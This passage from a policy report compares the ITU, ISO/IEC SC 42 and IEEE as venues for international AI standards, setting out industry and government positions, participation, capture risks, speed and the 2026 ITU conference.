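Suppose two companies each report that AI does 60% of their research, but one counts lines of code and the other counts experiments that no employee designed. A government could not compare the figures, or tell which company needed closer attention, until both used the same definition. This is a stronger case for early standardisation than ITI allowed for in 2019, because the risk could arrive before the technology settles.

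OpenAI said the standards would not be licences or approval requirements, and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. ITU Recommendations work the same way. OpenAI wanted American leadership partly for strategic reasons. The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the alternative was a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system".

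China is missing from the proposal's membership, although it has leading AI developers and belongs to the ITU. Constantin lists institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. OpenAI could reply that a small group with technical staff can agree faster, and that other countries can adopt the results later. That would work better for a reporting format than for any limit on self-improving AI, which one large country could undo by staying out.

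OpenAI compared its plan to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards and keep their national authority. These examples weaken the case for avoiding intergovernmental bodies, because the International Civil Aviation Organization, which adopts the shared aviation standards, is a UN agency, and the Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators.

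OpenAI still supports standards led by companies. In another statement that September, it promised to work with other leading AI developers on a voluntary effort "with or without government support". In June, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* had announced that the company was a founder of the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. OpenAI also listed the other standards efforts it contributes to, including SC 42, a NIST-led consortium and the Internet Engineering Task Force, but the list did not include the ITU or IEEE.

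### Executives on an ITU commission

Other AI companies have a visible connection with the ITU. In July 2026, the agency helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff. Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) lists 44 founding members, 27 of them from companies or investment funds. Members include Brad Smith of Microsoft, James Manyika of Google, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the head of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. The list includes no one from OpenAI, IBM or Meta, and no US government official.

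The AI for Good Global Commission's members meet once a year, examine policy questions and issue calls to action, according to its *About the Commission*. The commission does not write standards, but it could still influence what governments ask standards bodies to do, because one of its focus areas is how much intervention responsible AI development needs. Benioff, quoted in Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), said the first meeting would focus on infrastructure, uses such as health and education, and trust and safety. Axios expected the group to struggle to agree on concrete goals, and thought it might have the most success bringing AI to people without internet access.

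A seat on the commission is fairly good evidence that a company is willing to work with the ITU, but poor evidence that it wants ITU standards for AI. The launch announcement contains no comment from Microsoft, Google or Amazon on which body should set such standards. An executive might value the ITU for its access to ministers in countries where the company hopes to sell, and still send the company's engineers to SC 42.

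### Where each group stands on the ITU

| Group | What it said about the ITU | Nearest position |
|---|---|---|
| ITI, 2019 | Nothing | Industry chooses the forum, with a preference for SC 42 |
| TechNet, SIIA and Business Roundtable, 2024 | Nothing | Industry leads; no clear view on the ITU |
| Fourteen associations, March 2025 | Nothing by name, but listed the UN | Use every forum, with the US and its companies leading |
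| ICC, 2025 | Listed it among standards bodies | Use every forum, with industry leading |
| CCIA, 2026 | Suggested links with its AI summit | UN forums for discussion, market-driven bodies for standards |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Left it off a list of standards efforts it contributes to | A US-led network of national institutes, plus voluntary industry work |
| Firms on the ITU commission, 2026 | Joined a body it convenes | Willing to work with the ITU; no stated view on its standards |

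None of these groups asked governments to keep the ITU out of AI or confine it to telecoms. But ICC wants new AI standards to meet an identified market need, have strong business support and not overlap with widely used standards. If the ITU proposed a general standard for managing AI risks, a company could accept its right to do so and still object that ISO and IEC already have one. Applied strictly, ICC's criteria would limit the ITU to telecoms and subjects that other standards bodies had not yet covered.

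## Where the two sides disagree, and what the evidence shows

### The case for the ITU

ICC bases its criteria on what businesses need, while supporters of a larger role for the ITU focus on countries that buy most of their AI from abroad and have little say in how it is tested. Onoe (2026), the ITU's standardisation director, writes in *AI for Good 2026* that only 32 countries have data centres specialised for AI. Developing countries other than China have half of the world's internet users but less than 10% of its data centre capacity. Onoe argues that open standards would give countries more freedom to choose their suppliers and the terms on which they buy.

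Suppose a health ministry buys a diagnostic system that stores its results in the supplier's own format. The supplier can then raise its price, because the ministry would have to pay to convert its stored results if it switched. A shared format would reduce the supplier's power to do this. But SC 42 or IEEE SA could write one as well as the ITU could, so the case for choosing the ITU depends on its membership, its training and its accountability to governments.

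Nearly every state belongs to the ITU, and each has one vote, regardless of size. Egypt used this at the ITU's 2025 development conference in Azerbaijan. Its communications ministry proposed a resolution on AI, which delegates adopted after more than ten days of negotiation, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. The resolution directs the ITU's development arm to provide technical help and training, especially to developing countries.

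The training is taking place, but on a small scale. In 2025, workshops in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia taught AI technology and standards to 253 people from 16 member states, or about 16 people per state, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). A separate course on AI governance opened in Geneva that October with participants from 33 countries, who draft five-year plans for governing AI in their own countries.

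Governments seem to want help with capacity-building. Organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance collected over 1,500 written submissions before the July 2026 event. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

Supporters also value public accountability. A government can instruct its ITU delegation, and in a country with a free parliament and press, legislators and journalists can ask why the delegation voted as it did. This accountability is weak when nobody outside the ministry knows the meeting took place.

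### Who is heard

| Venue | Countries | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | 194 member states | Over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations |
| SC 42 | 49 participating and 26 observing national bodies | Over 800 experts |
| IEEE SA | No national membership; 107 government bodies from 64 countries in its engagement programme | Individuals or organisations, depending on the project |

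On these figures, roughly 120 ITU member states have no seat in SC 42, even as observers. Advocates of market-led standards can reply that membership is a poor measure of influence, since a state may belong to the ITU because it needs to coordinate radio frequencies and never send anyone to a meeting about AI. The ITU's best attendance figures are for its large conferences, and delegates at a conference on the agency's mandate do not draft test methods there.

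SC 42 has the same gap between membership and influence. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards. One said AI had the most diverse standards process they had worked in. But interviewees said that delegations from richer countries were far larger and more active, and that members from the Global South often abstained. They also said that civil society organisations and small and medium-sized firms were under-represented.

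SC 42 does not count abstentions, so they lower the number of votes needed to meet the two-thirds test. If 15 of the 45 participating members in the earlier voting example abstained, 20 votes in favour would be enough instead of 30. Members with the resources to study every draft therefore gain influence without any change to the rules.

Time is as scarce as money. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

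The American vote in SC 42 shows how companies can gain influence through a national seat. ANSI is the member, but a committee of INCITS, a standards organisation that ITI has long sponsored, works out the American position. Companies make up much of that committee, and federal agencies such as NIST also take part. When ITI recommended SC 42 to the government in 2019, its own members were already helping to decide how the United States would vote there.

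A similar comparison for IEEE is hardly possible. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes and drafts standards at many institutions. IEEE's open participation and balance rule are useful safeguards, but they do not show how many people from Kenya or Bolivia voted on the bias standard.

The ITU therefore has a clear lead in how many countries can shape the mandate, but nobody has shown that it has the same lead when experts write the text. At the Plenipotentiary Conference, it trails in how much say it gives companies and civil society groups. They attend as observers, without a vote and with few chances to speak in the main meetings, as the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) explains. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, is one of those observers.

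### Who can capture the process

American critics of intergovernmental bodies worry most about China. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* reports.

The ITU's work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products, lends some support to this worry. Chinese experts led the work on Recommendation F.748.44, an ITU standard for testing these models, approved in March 2025. The ITU's Study Group 21 has continued to work on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and this was the basis for a workshop at the July 2026 AI for Good summit. At the summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research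 institute, also invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models, according to Tanner and colleagues.

Leading a project is different from capturing it. A captured benchmark might draw half of its 1,000 questions from Chinese school examinations, which would favour developers who train on that material, or award safety points to a model that refuses to discuss politics. Foreign buyers who relied on the score would be adopting those choices. To show capture, a critic would need to find something like this in the text and explain why other countries did not block it. On the ITU's faster route, two opposing states can stop a draft at a study group meeting, so an American delegation that disliked a Chinese draft would need only one ally.

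Embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in the physical world, is a weaker example. Study Group 21 has produced a new standard on it, and the ITU has set up a focus group, a temporary body that does preparatory work for standards. China's large robotics industry has an obvious interest in both. But the ITU's listing for the standard doesn't identify who proposed or edited it, so it is not evidence of Chinese control.

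If the work moved to SC 42, China would still have a vote, but it could not block a policy text alone. It would need the votes of many other national bodies.

Large companies can influence those other votes more easily than small ones. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that big technology firms place experts in several national committees at once. A firm with offices in 20 countries could put the same argument to 20 national committees, each of which might regard it as local expertise, while a small firm in one country can hope to sway only one vote. In the earlier example, where 60 national bodies vote, 16 negative votes would defeat an SC 42 draft because they are more than a quarter of the total.

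The interviews are good evidence that insiders see this influence, but they do not show which clauses any company changed. The influence is also uneven. Interviewees described OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI as largely absent from standards work, because they had no tradition of it and their products do not need shared standards to function. Unlike a phone, which has to connect to other companies' networks, a chatbot can succeed without following any standard on bias.

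### Which venue is faster, and which knows more

Business groups associate top-down processes with delay, but the dated examples do not support a simple ranking:

| Example | Start | Published | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000, ethics in system design | Announced September 2016 | 2021 | About five years |
| IEEE 7003, algorithmic bias | | January 2025 | Seven years |
| ISO/IEC 22989, AI terms | SC 42's first meeting, April 2018 | 2022 | About four years after that meeting |

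These are hard subjects, and two of the three come from a series with slow volunteers, so a routine standard takes less time. Roberts and Ziosi give 18, 24 or 36 months for an ISO standard. The ITU can approve a finished technical text after a four-week last call, but this covers only the final step, so F.748.44's approval date does not show how long it took to write.

For a model developer, all three venues are slow compared with how quickly AI improves. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size roughly every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, the tasks would grow about sixfold during an 18-month standards project, so a test that was demanding when the committee began could be trivial by the time it voted.

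Onoe accepts that standards need to keep pace with AI agents. In July 2026, the ITU launched a focus group on making agents' behaviour trustworthy and accountable (Tanner, *New ITU focus group aims to make agentic AI trustworthy and accountable*). An ITU study group was already drafting standards on agents' identities and security. An agent that books freight with another company's agent needs some way to prove whom it represents, and the ITU has long experience with identity and security across networks.

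On fairness, by contrast, Roberts and Ziosi found that ISO/IEC and IEEE had done most of the relevant work, while the ITU's AI standards concentrated on networks and mentioned fairness only in passing, for example in health. The ITU's total of more than 470 AI standards and related publications is consistent with this finding because it includes unfinished work and subjects such as image coding and 5G. The venue with the most expertise therefore depends on the subject.

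Speed also conflicts with broad participation. Interviewees said that people who could attend only some meetings often reopened questions that a committee had nearly settled. ISO and IEC have faster procedures for adopting documents from outside organisations, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that lighter scrutiny makes corporate capture easier.

They propose that formal standards bodies write stable, internationally agreed procedures, while industry consortia and government AI safety institutes supply the technical details. For example, a standard might require developers to test for bias before release and after every major update, while a consortium revised the test every few months. This seems sensible for fast-moving models, but it would move some important choices, such as which questions to include in a test, to groups with even narrower membership.

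### Should the ITU work on governance and ethics?

American policy on this question has changed sharply. Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) was one of the drafts behind Resolution 214, and Australia, Canada and the United States (2024) proposed a companion resolution on the ITU's AI standards work. Both proposals date from the Biden administration.

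The Trump administration has been more hostile to international bodies. In the AI Action Plan, it supported cooperation among "likeminded nations" but objected to burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. The United States later voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*.

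In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told an Atlantic Council audience that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He was more open to working with other countries on cybersecurity, physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but said the administration had not yet decided how to do so. His quoted words are narrower than Nextgov's headline, which described the policy as opposition to global AI standards. A voluntary test method is not governance by a supranational body, and NIST was still promoting industry-led international standards three months earlier.

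For Doha, the United States proposed no change to the ITU's constitution or convention because, according to its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), governments could change the ITU's direction more easily by revising resolutions. The United States then proposed revising Resolution 214 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI of every kind. Anthony Rutkowski, who wanted to keep the existing resolution, wrote in CircleID that the revision would also have removed references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics. He called the five rival proposals modest. They came from African, European and Arab groups of states, from Australia, and jointly from China, India and Vietnam.

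The American proposal had a reasonable argument behind it. The ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), the text of Resolution 214, calls for the agency to work on AI related to telecommunications and digital technologies "within its mandate and core competencies". It does not mention ethics or regulation, yet the ITU now teaches AI governance, advises on national AI strategies and helps to run the UN's Global Dialogue. A government might fairly ask who authorised this work. The ITU cites several other ITU and UN resolutions as its authority.

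Ethical choices are also hard to settle internationally. An American rule of thumb says that discrimination may be present if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. The hiring tool in the IEEE 7000 example shortlisted 192 applicants with a career gap for every 240 without one, exactly 80%, so it would just have passed if the rule covered carers. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said a system following this rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. That objection applies to SC 42 and IEEE SA as much as to the ITU.

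A ban on ethics would be difficult to apply, however, because technical tests often contain ethical choices. Suppose an ITU study group writes a test for speech recognition on phone networks. An average error rate of 6% may hide rates of 4% for one accent and 12% for another. Reporting the two rates separately is useful engineering, and it also supports regulation against discrimination. Officials could therefore call the work ethics or quality of service, depending on whether they wanted to stop it or continue it.

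The conference ended on 27 November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the ITU's 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. The published priorities listed in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) include the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support for international AI standards that make digital networks more efficient and resilient, and help for developing countries to build AI skills. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) described this as an expansion of the ITU's AI work.

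The final wording of Resolution 214 is not public. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the closing day, but only authorised users can read them, which is hard to reconcile with the argument from public accountability. The published priorities do not mention governance or ethics. That could mean the United States won some of what it wanted, or that delegates kept close to the 2022 text, which does not mention them either. The summary does show that governments did not take AI standards away from the ITU.

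The US government's position went further than industry's. None of the trade associations or companies discussed earlier publicly asked for a ban on ITU work on ethics, and several executives sit on a commission the ITU helped launch. The Internet Society strongly opposes a larger ITU role in running the internet, but it supports ITU studies of AI that stay within the ITU's technical remit and do not duplicate work elsewhere. This position is closer to ICC's than to the US proposal.

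### Cooperation between the bodies

In December 2025, IEC, ISO and the ITU issued the Seoul Statement at a summit where more than 300 participants from 65 countries were expected. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists four commitments. The three organizations promise to consider "socio-technical dimensions", meaning how people and institutions affect what a system does, and to study how standards and human rights affect each other. They also promise a more inclusive community of standards writers and more public-private work on AI skills.

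With the first two commitments, ISO and IEC, which American business groups recommend as market-driven, have promised to address the kind of social questions that the United States wanted to keep out of the ITU. A government that objects to ethics in international standards would now have to object to SC 42's parent organisations as well as the ITU.

Practical cooperation goes further than the statement and includes IEEE, which did not sign it. The shared database of AI standards had grown to over 800 entries by March 2026, and by July it covered seven organisations. The ITU and ISO/IEC are jointly developing JPEG AI, which uses machine learning to compress images. The ITU and IEEE's humanitarian technology programme have also run a challenge to build generative AI tools for public services in the Gambia, Lesotho and Bangladesh.

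This makes a strict choice between the ITU and market-led bodies seem unnecessary for much of the technical work. But the Seoul Statement's four commitments do not specify which organisation should take up a new subject first, or what happens when two of them want it. A buyer can use a database to find two overlapping tests and still not know which to use, and Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees already felt overwhelmed by the number of documents available.
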